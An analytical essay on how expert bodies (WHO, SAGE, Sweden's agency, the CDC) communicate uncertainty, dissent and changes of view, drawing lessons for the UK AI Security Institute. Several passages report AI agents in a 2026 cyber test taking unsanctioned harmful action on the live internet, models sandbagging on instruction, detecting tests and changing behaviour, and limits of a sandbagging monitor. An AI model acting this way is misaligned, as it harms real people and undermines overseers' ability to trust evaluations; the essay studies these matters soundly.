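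"No good evidence yet" is very different from "no". Suppose you think there's a 50% chance that a virus is airborne, and you run a study that would find proof only 20% of the time if it were. If the study finds nothing, the chance that the virus is airborne falls only to 44% (0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5)). If the study would have found proof 90% of the time, the chance falls to 9%. The numbers are illustrative, but the WHO had evidence much closer to the weak study's, and it announced as fact that the virus was not airborne.

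The proof an adviser needs should depend on how much harm the advice would do if it were wrong. A regulator is right to demand strong proof before approving a drug, because a bad drug can kill people. If the WHO had wrongly told people to open windows, the harm would have been colder rooms. There is still a reasonable case for a high standard of proof before calling the virus airborne. Doing so would have implied that health workers needed better masks than most hospitals could get, and an agency that changes its guidance with every new study would be useless. But a high standard could only justify saying that it was an open question whether the virus was airborne.

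British websites were slow to change as well. NHS Providers' *UK Covid-19 Inquiry public hearings* (2023) summarises the evidence of Catherine Noakes, an engineer who advised SAGE. In autumn 2020 she complained that Public Health England and the NHS said nothing online about airborne spread. Public Health England changed its pages quickly, but the NHS changed its own only after she raised the matter again in February and June 2021.

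### Masks

Early advice on masks had some of the same faults but is easier to defend. In April 2020 the WHO said there was no evidence that healthy people in the community could protect themselves from infection by wearing a mask. On 5 June it advised governments to encourage masks where the virus was spreading widely and people couldn't keep their distance. By then there was more evidence that people without symptoms could infect others, which is a reason to wear a mask even when you feel well. Masks had also been in short supply. According to NHS Providers, Peter Horby, who chaired the advisory group NERVTAG, told the Inquiry that in April 2020 the British government feared that recommending masks would divert them from health care.

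Both are good reasons for changing the advice, but advisers had to give them honestly at the start. In February 2020 the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks because they were not effective for the general public and because health workers needed them. Many people wondered why masks would work only for nurses. The two claims can both be true, because health workers face more exposure and know how to fit a mask. But if Adams had said only that nurses should have the masks first, people would have had less reason to call the later advice a reversal.

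### How to change a position in public

The most useful thing an advisory body can do is say in advance what evidence would change its mind. In July 2020 the WHO could have said that airborne spread was plausible, that people should open windows in the meantime, and that it would consider the matter settled if, say, three careful investigations found infections between people who had never been close to each other. Its critics would then have known what evidence to look for, and the WHO would have found it harder to keep raising the standard, intentionally or not.

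Dating each version lets readers see when a judgement is out of date, as the 4,000-deaths scenario was. Each change also needs an explanation and some publicity. The WHO made its April 2021 change on a web page without a press conference, so a hospital manager who had read the original "fact" might easily have missed it. A good notice shows the old judgement next to the new one and whether the evidence, the circumstances or only the wording has changed.

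Conditions fixed in advance can prove foolish, since nobody knows at the start of a crisis which evidence will matter. An adviser should be free to depart from them, as long as it says so and explains why. If an AI safety institute announces that a particular score would count as dangerous, a developer may also be tempted to release a model that scores just below it. The institute may therefore have to keep some of its tests secret while publishing the general kind of result that would alarm it.

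AISI's *Incident Report* and its sequel come close to following this rule. In July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's cyber tests took harmful action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs its tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, reported that AISI had made all three changes and could resume most evaluation activity. Readers could compare the promise with the result, although AISI itself decided whether it had met its conditions.

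### "No evidence" of dangerous AI

A statement that testers found no evidence of a dangerous capability has the same weakness as the WHO's post if nobody says how likely they were to find it if it existed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives reasons to think such tests can miss capabilities. AISI often couldn't retrain models for a dangerous task, didn't give them as much computing power as the models could use, and didn't always build special software around them. When it spent two weeks improving the software around one leading model, the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points.

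In the report's most reassuring statement, AISI wrote that there was "not yet evidence" of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves or deliberately underperforming in tests (sandbagging). That statement was about the models' behaviour. When AISI examined their abilities, it found that some could sandbag when told to, and that success on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

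The wording is much better than the WHO's. "Not yet" makes clear that the answer may change, and the main text explains how AISI looked for sandbagging. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that a model intended to underperform. It found none, but acknowledged that models might be sandbagging in ways the monitor couldn't detect.

If something doesn't happen in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. For 2,700 test records, the limit is about 0.1%, or 1 in 900. But this assumes that the monitor catches every case. If it catches only one in ten, the limit rises to about 1.1%. It also assumes that the records resemble the situations we care about. They may not, because AISI saw a few models detect that they were in a test and change their behaviour. The most important number is therefore how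 often the monitor catches deliberate sandbagging. AISI could estimate this by telling models to sandbag and counting how many cases the monitor misses.

A reassurance about AI also goes out of date quickly. The Trends Report covered models released up to October 2025. In the July 2026 incident, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The actions were neither sandbagging nor self-replication, so they didn't contradict what AISI had written. But a minister who remembered only that AISI had seen no sign of models misbehaving on their own would have been unprepared for the incident. A safer summary would specify the behaviour, the models, the date and how likely the test was to miss that behaviour.

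### Extrapolating AI progress

In the same report, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that AI systems could complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling every eight months. AISI warned that the report "should not be read as a forecast", and the main text called eight months an estimated upper bound, so progress might well be faster. The summary left out that qualification, much as the figure of 65,000 deaths reached the public without its own.

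AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* revisited the estimate in 2026. By February, AISI had calculated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend implied. AISI said it didn't know whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

AISI deserves credit for setting its old and new estimates side by side. It did the same for models that anyone can download, which it now puts 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But AISI made the 4.7-month estimate internally and seems not to have published it until spring. The public therefore seems to have had the slower figure for a few months while AISI had a better one, which is a milder version of what Hine found in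 2009.

A trend line describes the past. Extending it into a projection assumes that progress continues at the same rate, and the result depends heavily on the rate chosen. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 9.8 months using data since 2019 and 5.7 months using data since 2024. The table starts with a model that can complete one-hour tasks and extends each rate for two years.

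| Estimate | Doubling time | Task length after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, data since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 hours | 5.5 hours |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 hours | 8 hours |
| Lyptus, data since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 hours | 19 hours |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 hours | 34 hours |

The longest projection is about six times the shortest, though the two organisations used different tasks and methods. When AISI left out one model at a time, its 4.7-month estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This shows that no single model was responsible for the trend, but not whether the trend will continue, and the next two models exceeded it. AISI also had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models completed nearly all of them, so the test could no longer measure how good they were.

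AISI then built harder tests. According to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had expected one of them to hold "for a lot longer" than it did. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), dated 1 December, reported that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never managed it. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what they can do rather than what the public can get them to do.

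AISI's admission is useful, but nobody can score "a lot longer" as they could a forecast such as a 20% chance that any model would solve the test before 2027. Underestimating progress does practical harm, because a company that expects slow progress will put off improving its defences. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after the result, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

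## Did secrecy and narrow membership damage SAGE?

Narrow membership probably made SAGE's advice worse in early 2020, because few members had reason to question its assumptions. Secrecy mainly hurt SAGE's reputation, though it also delayed outside scrutiny that might have caught mistakes.

### Who was in the room?

Vallance and Whitty worked with SAGE's secretariat to draw up the first list of invitees. They chose experts in the most obviously relevant fields, including people who had modelled earlier epidemics such as Ebola. Vallance told the Covid-19 Inquiry that there was a tendency to appoint scientists who were "known", and that this was a "risk to diversity". Hallett found no systematic process for avoiding it.

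Other groups recruited in much the same way. The Scottish government's advisory group drew its members from existing networks, and had epidemiologists, virologists and behavioural scientists but nobody with direct expertise in health economics or ethics. Leon Danon, a modeller at Bristol, said that two London institutions dominated the modelling group SPI-M, and that this made its advice "less robust than it could have been". Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired the behavioural group SPI-B, said there had been no time to search widely for members. Only people who could get away from their jobs and home commitments could contribute much, and most of them were unpaid.

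SAGE also had no working group on social care until May 2020. Modellers studying care homes didn't know at first that some staff worked in several homes and could carry the virus between them, which any care-home manager could have told them.

SAGE also drew almost all its participants from UK institutions. *Coronavirus*, the critical October 2021 report by the House of Commons Health and Social Care and Science and Technology Committees, counted 87 participants, only one of them from an institution outside the UK. (The count excludes Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company DeepMind, because he attended in a personal capacity.) The UK's own nations were unevenly represented. Northern Ireland received no invitation to the first meeting, and the Welsh invitee didn't attend because health wasn't part of his job.

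The best reason to think a broader group would have given better advice comes from Richard Horton, editor of The Lancet. His journal published three papers on the Chinese outbreak in late January, which reported that a third of the patients described needed intensive care. Horton told MPs that none of the three was in the evidence SAGE had released. SAGE would have been less likely to overlook a doctor from Wuhan than these papers, though inviting one would have been difficult.

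On the other hand, Matt Hancock, then health secretary, said that his suspicion that people without symptoms were spreading the virus went against a decades-old global scientific consensus. Foreign experts might well have held the same view as that consensus. Whitty also warned that inviting every possible group would make SAGE "impossibly large" and leave less time for argument. The need to keep SAGE small is a weak reason for giving so many seats to the same few institutions, and a good reason to rotate people through them.

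Hallett recommended a register of willing experts, updated through open calls for applications. The UK Government already keeps a register, but it described open calls only as a "longer-term ambition" because assessing applicants takes staff and money. The time to hold an open competition is between emergencies, because nobody can run one in the first week of an epidemic.

### Groupthink and the minutes

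Groupthink occurs when a group's wish to agree stops it from examining alternatives. The Commons committees saw "a degree of groupthink" in the consensus between ministers and their advisers. One of their main pieces of evidence was the unanimous view of SAGE's 23 participants on 13 March 2020 that complete suppression would cause a second peak.

Unanimity doesn't prove groupthink, since people also agree when the evidence is good. SAGE also changed its advice three days later. Vallance said it did so because the modellers had seen cases doubling every three days, faster than they had thought. A group unwilling to reconsider wouldn't have changed its advice so quickly. But SAGE was responding to British data, and the evidence from East Asia had already been available for weeks. The charge of groupthink therefore fits SAGE's assumptions about which policies were possible better than it fits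 its reading of the data.

Ministers and their aides didn't supply the challenge that SAGE lacked. Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, told the MPs that he had been afraid to demand a change of plan in case he was wrong. The committees suggested borrowing "red teaming" from national security, which uses a separate team whose job is to attack a plan.

SAGE's defenders say its consensus was never meant to hide disagreement. Whitty told the Inquiry that SAGE gave a central view and, where necessary, indicated the spread of opinion around it. The minutes only partly support his account. Some graded the group's confidence, but Hallett found that they left out minority and dissenting opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist who sat on SPI-M, thought that reporting only the majority view might itself have given an impression of groupthink.

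Recording dissent gives a minister information that a statement of uncertainty can leave out. Suppose all 15 members of one committee think a policy has a 60% chance of working, while in another, nine members are sure it will work and six are sure it won't. Both committees could truthfully report "about 60%", but only the second has six dissenters whose reasons a minister could learn from.

Whitty pointed out that ministers had other ways to hear the range of views. He and Vallance described that range in their briefings, and officials from government departments sat in on the meetings. These briefings and meetings informed only the people present and left no record that anyone could check later.

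SAGE had good reasons for seeking a consensus. Hine's review of swine flu had asked for a single rounded statement of the science. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M, said that producing one delayed the advice by two days at most. Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, argued that a prime minister who heard several opinions would ask which expert to listen to and then decide based on that one person's view.

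Hallett kept the consensus system because recording every variant of opinion would take too long. That's reasonable, but SAGE could have recorded only the strongest objection and roughly how many people shared it, which takes a sentence or two. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee publishes each member's vote on interest rates, and markets still accept the result. SAGE's scientists were mostly volunteers, and some received threats, so a count without names would suit them better.

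### Four months of secrecy

Before Covid-19, the government released SAGE's papers only once an emergency was over. This did little harm during the volcanic ash emergency, but in 2020 it meant ministers told the public they were following the science while refusing to disclose that science or who had provided it. The government published the first SAGE papers on 20 March, the participants' names on 4 May and the minutes on 29 May, more than four months after the first meeting.

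In late April the Guardian revealed that Cummings had been attending SAGE meetings. Downing Street replied that he had gone to listen and understand, and wasn't a member. His attendance may have been innocent, since officials regularly attended as observers and could ask questions. But neither the attendance list nor the minutes had been published, so nobody outside could tell whether he had influenced the scientists. Many people had made up their minds by the time the minutes appeared.

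Vallance, who had pushed for publication, told a House of Lords committee that July that SAGE had "definitely made a mistake". According to Research Professional News' *Patrick Vallance and Chris Whitty say advisory group should have published minutes*, he added that the speculation had been "far more exciting and fruity than the truth". Whitty agreed that it was an error.

The more serious harm may have been that outsiders could not check SAGE's evidence until it was published. Horton noticed the three missing papers within five days of SAGE's first release of evidence. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023), an opinion piece, argues that the unpublished minutes contained another error, a doubling time that was too long, which may have led the government to believe the UK was further behind Italy than it was.

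Suppose, for illustration, that Italy has 16 times as many cases as Britain, which puts Britain four doublings behind. If cases double every five days, ministers have 20 days before Britain reaches Italy's current case count. If they double every three days, ministers have 12. Outside scientists could estimate the doubling time from published case counts, but they couldn't tell SAGE that its estimate was wrong without knowing what it was.

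Publication only helps if somebody in government listens to the replies. In April 2020 two Nobel laureates, Paul Nurse and Peter Ratcliffe, wrote to Hancock about infection without symptoms and the need for testing. They got no substantive answer until July, when a correspondence clerk replied.

There's little sign that SAGE's secrecy did lasting damage to public trust in scientists, which remained high in Britain. It did more to alienate other scientists, some of whom set up a rival committee.

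### Independent SAGE

Sir David King, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2000 to 2007, convened Independent SAGE in spring 2020 with help from The Citizens, a non-profit journalism organisation. Its members, about a dozen scientists and other professionals, gave advice in public. In its *Statement On The House Of Commons Report "Coronavirus"*, the group said that concerns about groupthink and transparency were "exactly the rationale" for its existence.

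The group published reports on subjects such as schools and contact tracing. From 26 June 2020, three days after the government ended its daily press conferences, it also held a weekly online briefing that up to 20,000 people watched. Members went through the latest data, usually discussed a topic with a guest, and spent the second half answering questions from journalists and the public.

Its members believe that many schools used their first report to justify reopening later than the government wanted, and that the group had some success with local and devolved governments. They think their influence on ministers in London was indirect at best. They also know of no occasion when they fundamentally disagreed with SAGE's advice, so they mostly offered openness rather than different science.

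*Lessons from the UK's handling of Covid-19* (Michie, Ball and colleagues, 2022) takes the existence of Independent SAGE as a sign that something was broken in the official system. Two of the paper's four authors belonged to the group, so they aren't neutral, but they do report the complaint that its name caused confusion and could imply that the real SAGE was compromised.

A more important criticism is that the group blurred science and advocacy. Its goal was to suppress the virus as far as possible while keeping restrictions to a minimum and protecting disadvantaged people. That goal is respectable, but it isn't a scientific finding. A parent who cared more about open schools could accept everything the group said about transmission and still reject its advice. The group's members didn't see this as a lapse, because they rejected a strict separation between science and policy. But they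 conceded that they should have stated their aim more often, and that a close group of like-minded scientists could fall into groupthink too.

### Did publication do the harm people feared?

The usual arguments for confidentiality are that scientists speak more freely in private, that publication can put people at risk, and that the public will misread what is published. SAGE's later history partly tests these arguments, because from 29 May 2020 it normally published its minutes and papers within two weeks.

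Publishing its minutes does not seem to have made SAGE less candid. According to Hallett, most participants would have welcomed publication from the start, and SAGE went on giving unwelcome advice. On 21 September 2020 it listed a short "circuit breaker" lockdown among the measures to consider at once, but the government chose milder ones. The minutes appeared three weeks later, on 12 October. SAGE's rules allowed a delay while papers were "under active policy consideration", which is when the public has most reason to want them. If minutes had been published within 48 hours, as the Commons committees proposed, the public would have known of the advice almost three weeks earlier.

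Michie and colleagues complain that the published minutes were general and timid, and question how accurately they reflected the discussions. The consensus format is a more likely cause than the prospect of publication. People may have written more cautiously for a public audience, but the minutes of early March 2020, which nobody expected to publish so soon, are just as general.

Publishing SAGE's minutes also helped readers check the advisers' claims for themselves. In July 2020 Vallance told MPs that on 16 or 18 March SAGE had advised introducing the remaining lockdown measures as soon as possible, which the MPs took to mean essentially a full lockdown. Reaction's *Vallance turns on Number 10 as Boris lays pathway to normality* compared his account with the minutes of 16 March, which recommended only "additional" social distancing measures.

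Many SAGE participants suffered abuse, and Whitty warned that good scientists might refuse to advise if it meant exposing their families. However, members of Independent SAGE were also abused, and Whitty was on television every week, so public appearances probably drew more abuse than being named in an attendance list. An advisory body can also publish participants' fields and institutions and let them choose whether to be named.

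People misread SAGE's role mainly because the government published too little. It released the scientific advice but not the economic advice, which encouraged people to think that scientists alone were making the decisions. Publishing more documents didn't solve this. Vallance, in *Transparency of data and information related to COVID-19*, pointed to more than 400 published items, and the UK Government's *Government response to Science and Technology Committee report* counted 684 by the end of April 2021. But Vallance was replying to the statistics regulator's complaint about figures used in public without their data, such as those behind the chart of 4,000 deaths a day, and publishing hundreds of other papers does not make up for omitting the data behind a figure shown on television.

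Hallett wants governments to publish all kinds of technical advice as soon as possible unless there is a good reason not to, such as national security. In its 2026 response, the UK Government agreed that openness matters but left the decision to "the government of the day", which would consider several factors including "public opinion". Allowing ministers to consider public opinion could undermine the recommendation, because they most want to withhold advice that would upset people.

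### The German minutes

Germany shows what can happen when disclosure comes years late. The crisis team at the Robert Koch Institute (RKI), the national public health agency, kept minutes throughout the pandemic. Multipolar, an online magazine hostile to the Covid-19 restrictions, sued to obtain them. In March 2024 the magazine published more than 2,000 pages, covering January 2020 to April 2021, with many passages blacked out.

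A redacted name in the entry for 16 March 2020 caused a furore by making an ordinary internal decision look like a plot. The entry recorded that the RKI had prepared a higher risk rating and would publish it once a certain person, whose name was blacked out, gave the signal. Critics suggested that a politician had ordered the change. The RKI said the person was a member of its own staff, and when it released the minutes with most of the redactions removed in May, the name was that of Lars Schaade, then the institute's vice-president.

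That July a group around the journalist Aya Velázquez published the full minutes up to 2023, which a former employee had leaked. They show that in November 2021, when the health minister, Jens Spahn, was speaking of a "pandemic of the unvaccinated", the crisis team noted that the phrase was wrong from a technical point of view because the whole population was contributing to the spread. The team also noted that the minister used it at every press conference, presumably on purpose, and that it could hardly be corrected. The phrase had some basis, since unvaccinated people were far more likely to become seriously ill, but the public should have heard the experts' objection in 2021, when it could still have affected the argument over restrictions on unvaccinated people.

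Late disclosure therefore brought the RKI suspicion over something harmless, and its correct objection came out too late to be useful. People also read passing remarks in rough notes as the institute's settled views, which supports one argument for confidentiality. A body that promptly publishes its conclusions and the main objections has less need to publish every remark.

### How open is AISI?

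AISI publishes a good deal, but mostly at its own discretion. When it described its approach to evaluations in February 2024, it said it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. It also said it would publish selected results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or national security information.

In May 2024 AISI published results for five models, identified only by colour. It reported that all of them were highly vulnerable to simple attempts to get round their safeguards, but readers couldn't tell which companies had made them. AISI has since become more open. It named Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its joint report with the American institute that November, and its 2026 posts on cyber attacks name the models. It has also released Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, so outsiders can examine how it works, though many of the test questions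 remain secret.

Selective publication is harder to detect than secrecy. If AISI tests ten models and publishes results for four, readers can't tell whether the other six results were unremarkable, alarming or embarrassing to a company. Some findings reach the public through the developer's "system card", a document describing a new model and its tests, and the developer decides what to include. In 2024 the Commons science committee asked the government to list the models AISI had tested before release, summarise the findings and say whether developers had made or refused any changes. Publishing this information would not reveal dangerous details.

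Outside review is also patchy. Academic journals review some of AISI's research, and joint tests let a second institute see the results. But journals are too slow for a model due out next week, and most outside scientists can't see the secret tests. The taskforce that became AISI had an advisory board with members from science and national security, but advising an organisation is different from checking its results.

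AISI's independence from AI companies raises similar questions. It recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI for senior technical posts, and it would struggle to test advanced models without people who have built them. The investor Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce, agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built large AI models. Staff who leave for an AI company come under the civil service's business appointment rules, which can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. The rules normally apply for a year to staff below the senior grades. However, a waiting period cannot prevent a tester from treating a future employer's models leniently while still working at AISI.

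AISI also does research with companies whose models it tests. In December 2025 it agreed a wider partnership with Google DeepMind that included joint publications and shared access to models and data. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business are among the backers of its Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control. This work may be valuable, and nothing suggests that it has changed a test result, but sceptics will bring up the partnership if AISI clears a partner's model.

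In September 2020 newspapers reported that Vallance held about £600,000 of shares in the drug company GSK, his former employer, which was working on a Covid-19 vaccine. The government said he had no part in commercial decisions about vaccines, but people learned of the shares from the press instead of from a public register. AISI could avoid this by publishing its testers' previous employers and financial interests, withholding names where security requires it, and by not letting testers evaluate models from companies they recently worked for.

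### What to publish, and when

AISI can't copy the rules proposed for SAGE unchanged, because some of its findings would help attackers, a risk that SAGE's minutes didn't pose. But only part of a test report is dangerous, and that doesn't justify keeping the rest secret. The suggested periods below run from the end of testing rather than from the model's release, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it.

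| Material | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Model, test dates, access given, type of test, links with the developer | Everyone | 30 days, or on release if sooner |
| Headline judgement, with its range, confidence and main dissent | Everyone | 30 days, or on release if sooner |
| Methods and detailed results, without dangerous content | Everyone | 90 days |
| Working attacks on safeguards | Developer, government and cleared reviewers | At once; the public learns that a flaw exists after 90 days |
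| Test questions and answers about weapons | Government and cleared reviewers | At once; review for release every year |

Computer security already works somewhat like this. Researchers who find a flaw in a program commonly give its maker 90 days to fix it before they publish. Because everyone knows the deadline in advance, the maker can't keep asking for more time, and people infer little from the delay.

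The cleared reviewers matter because the public has to take the restricted part on trust. They should come from outside both AISI and the AI companies, see everything, and state publicly whether the headline judgement fairly summarises the secret evidence. Two or three people could do this for each important test.

Even a headline can sometimes be dangerous. If AISI announced that a particular model is good at designing pathogens, people who want to cause harm would learn which one to use. In such cases, AISI should be able to delay the announcement, but it should record the reason, set a new date and tell the reviewers. Commercial embarrassment and public opinion shouldn't count as reasons for delay.

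Deadlines also need someone to enforce them. The vaccine committee JCVI was supposed to publish its minutes within six weeks, but Michie and colleagues report that it did not for most of 2021, while it was making a controversial decision about vaccinating children. A parliamentary committee with a list of AISI's completed tests could ask about every overdue report. Under this system, the American institute's halt to publication would have shown up as a series of missed deadlines.

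The scheme's biggest weakness is that companies can refuse to be tested if they dislike the terms. AISI should therefore offer every developer the same terms before testing starts, when neither side knows the result. A company could still refuse, but it would be turning down a standard agreement that its competitors had signed, and it couldn't wait for a bad result before asking for secrecy.

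## Does formal independence protect an expert body from political pressure?

Formal independence can help an expert body resist political pressure, but it doesn't stop the body from being wrong. Swedish ministers let their Public Health Agency lead the response to Covid-19 in early 2020, and an official commission later found that the country had done too little and acted too late. The American CDC had little formal independence. Political appointees interfered with its guidance in 2020, and since 2025 the administration has replaced its whole vaccine committee and dismissed its director.

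The American protections that worked best were outside the health department. Courts blocked some of the changes, while states and medical societies gave their own advice.

### What the Swedish constitution forbids

Chapter 12 of the Instrument of Government, the main part of Sweden's constitution, protects the country's agencies. No public authority, including parliament, may determine how an agency decides a particular case when the agency is applying the law or using its powers over an individual or a municipality. A minister can't tell the tax agency what a company owes or a health agency which restaurant to close.

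This rule is narrower than many people think. It covers rulings on particular cases, so it doesn't apply to advice that a whole country practise social distancing. The same chapter places most agencies under the government, which appoints their heads, sets their tasks and can issue regulations of its own.

People disagree about how much the constitution explains Sweden's response. The economist Lars Jonung argued in *Sweden's constitution decides its exceptional Covid-19 policy* (2020) that it left ministers little choice, partly because it protects freedom of movement and doesn't provide for a peacetime state of emergency. Several ministers also blamed the country's administrative model. Sweden's COVID-19 commission (2022) concluded instead that the government could exercise "quite far-reaching control" over its agencies and could have overcome the obstacles.

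The events of late 2020 support the commission's view. That autumn, under the same constitution as in March, the government restricted alcohol sales in restaurants and limited public gatherings to eight people without waiting for the agency to ask. Jonung's argument is stronger for business closures, because the government lacked broad powers to order them until a temporary pandemic law took effect in January 2021. But ministers only started work on that law in August 2020.

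The government's deference in the spring was therefore largely a choice. Ministers had no objection to the agency setting the pace, so nobody really tested the constitutional rule. Although Sweden is good evidence of what happens when a government defers to its experts, it only weakly indicates whether the rule would stop a hostile minister.

### What the Swedish commission found

The commission criticised the "slowness of response" in an interim report, *Sweden in the pandemic* (2021). Many Swedes had spent the late-February school holiday skiing in northern Italy, and the commission's final report, in February 2022, said the authorities should have told them to stay at home for at least a week after returning. It also said Sweden should have temporarily closed indoor places such as restaurants, shopping centres and hairdressers by mid-March. The commission called it "remarkable" that Sweden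 took until 29 March to lower the limit on public gatherings to 50 people.

Sweden's Public Health Agency was slow to act partly because it wanted evidence first. Swedish law requires measures against infectious disease to rest on science and proven experience, and nobody had proven experience of a new virus. A rule like this protects people from arbitrary decisions by ministers, but it also favours waiting in the first weeks of an epidemic. The WHO's standard of proof for airborne spread also favoured waiting.

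The commission preferred the fire service's approach of sending enough engines for a fairly large fire and calling some back if they aren't needed. Sweden's economic policy worked more like this. The government and the central bank moved so fast and set aside so much that the state used only half of the more than 300 billion kronor budgeted for special pandemic measures in 2020.

The agency also thought the country could shield older people while the virus spread among everyone else. The commission called this "more of a hope than a plan of action". The virus got into many care homes, and at times that spring Sweden had one of the highest death rates in Europe.

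Too much depended on one agency and on its director-general, Johan Carlson, who was legally responsible for its assessments, although most Swedes associated the strategy with Tegnell. The agency set up an outside reference group on 17 April 2020, after it had settled its general approach, and the group rarely met. Ministers also sought few other views. In July they accepted three scenarios covering a whole year, and they didn't ask for regular analyses until late November. On 8 October they saw information that looked worse than the agency's worst case, and the commission thought they should have acted on it at once.

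The agency's early risk assessments described the current situation, but other officials, including some at the civil contingencies agency, sometimes mistook them for forecasts. On 10 March 2020 the agency raised its assessment of the risk of community transmission from moderate to very high in a single step. Anyone who had read "moderate" as a prediction would have had little time to prepare.

The commission still considered the broadly voluntary approach "fundamentally correct". It let people keep more of their freedom, and younger children stayed in school. The commission wasn't convinced that long or repeated lockdowns were necessary. This is consistent with its criticism of the spring response, because a country can rely on advice most of the time and still close restaurants for a few weeks while it finds out how serious the outbreak is.

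Independence also made it harder to hold anyone responsible. The commission pointed out that citizens can call a government to account but not an agency. It blamed the director-general for the limited early measures but held the government ultimately responsible, which had accepted the agency's assessments largely uncritically until late autumn.

### Did Sweden do well or badly?

Sweden fared worse than its neighbours in the first wave of Covid-19. By the end of June 2020 it had recorded more than 5,000 deaths from the disease, roughly five times as many per person as Denmark and more than ten times as many as Norway. But its excess mortality over 2020 and 2021 was among the lowest in Europe, according to Bloomberg News' *Swedish Covid Inquiry Finds Fault With Nation’s Initial Response* (2022).

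Excess mortality is the number of deaths above an expected baseline, so it depends on the baseline chosen. Statistics Sweden counted 98,124 deaths in 2020 and 91,958 in 2021. The average for 2015 to 2019 was about 90,960 a year, which gives around 8,200 excess deaths over the two years, or 4.5%. But only 88,766 people died in 2019, an unusually low number. With 2019 as the baseline, the excess is about 12,600, or 7.1%.

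Both calculations are crude because they ignore population growth, ageing and the long-term fall in death rates. Defenders of the Swedish strategy prefer the longer baseline and add that low mortality in 2019 left more frail people alive in early 2020. That can explain some of the deaths, but it can hardly explain a death rate ten times Norway's.

The comparison also depends on the end date. Denmark, Finland and Norway had high mortality in 2022, so Sweden compares better with them over three years than over one. Its neighbours may have only postponed some deaths, though delaying infection until after vaccination would normally prevent many deaths.

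The commission used Sweden's low two-year total to argue that the effect of lockdowns was "highly uncertain". The total is a fair reason for doubt but a weak test of lockdowns, because countries with worse outbreaks were more likely to impose them. It also doesn't show that the agency's decisions in March 2020 were right, because Sweden had more compulsory restrictions by the second winter and later had vaccines.

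Denmark's experience complicates the view that politicians should always follow their experts. Its government closed the borders in March 2020 although the Danish Health Authority hadn't recommended it. The closure may not be why Danish deaths stayed low, but Denmark came through the first wave much better than a country whose government was unwilling to go beyond its agency's advice.

### The CDC in 2020

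The CDC had no such legal barrier between its scientists and politicians. On 25 February 2020, Nancy Messonnier, a senior CDC official, warned reporters that the virus could severely disrupt everyday life. The warning "angered" President Trump, according to an October 2022 report by the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. The next day, the White House took control of communications about the virus. CDC officials then needed approval from the vice-president's office to speak to the media, and they couldn't hold telephone briefings for months (Law360, *Trump Restricted CDC On COVID Info, House Panel Says*, 2022).

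Political appointees also interfered with the guidance itself. The Hill's *Trump officials interfered with CDC guidance for political purposes, House panel finds* lists affected documents on religious services, a meatpacking plant, polling places, restaurants and coronavirus testing. Robert Redfield, the CDC's director at the time, told the subcommittee's staff that guidance was sometimes "compromised".

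They also tried to alter or block the CDC's scientific reports in the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*, which doctors treat much like a journal. The CDC changed the editorial process after Alex Azar, then health secretary, warned the agency to "get in line", according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s CDC Changed Weekly Reports, House Covid Panel Finds* (2022). Officials who resisted had reason to fear for their jobs. Diamond (2022), in *CDC Officials Describe Intense Pressure, Job Threats From Trump White House*, reports a months-long campaign against Anne Schuchat, the deputy director, whose assessments some appointees found too grim.

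Democrats ran the subcommittee, and it had a political motive. It published a list of 61 instances of interference on 30 October 2020, days before the presidential election, according to its report *The Trump Administration's Pattern of Political Interference in the Nation's Coronavirus Response* (2021). Republican staff complained in *Select Subcommittee Republicans' Findings and Democrats' Failures* (2022) that the majority had used the subcommittee as a "hatchet" against the former administration.

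The main findings are still credible, because much of the testimony came from people who worked at the CDC, including Redfield, whom Trump had chosen as director. The non-partisan Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in April 2022 that the CDC and three other health bodies had no procedures for reporting political interference. Some employees said they had seen what they considered interference but had not reported it, partly because they feared retaliation.

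Schuchat's claim that clearer messages would have saved lives is plausible, but nobody can say how many, since state governors made most of the binding rules.

Some of the decisions were rightly the White House's to make. Closing a border, for example, affects trade and asylum as well as infection. But the administration presented its border closure as a public health order from the CDC. Martin Cetron, who ran the division responsible for quarantine, said the document was "handed to us", according to KRDO. He declined to work on it, and Redfield signed it. When the Swedish government wanted stricter rules than its agency had asked for, it issued them in its own name, so the public could tell who had decided.

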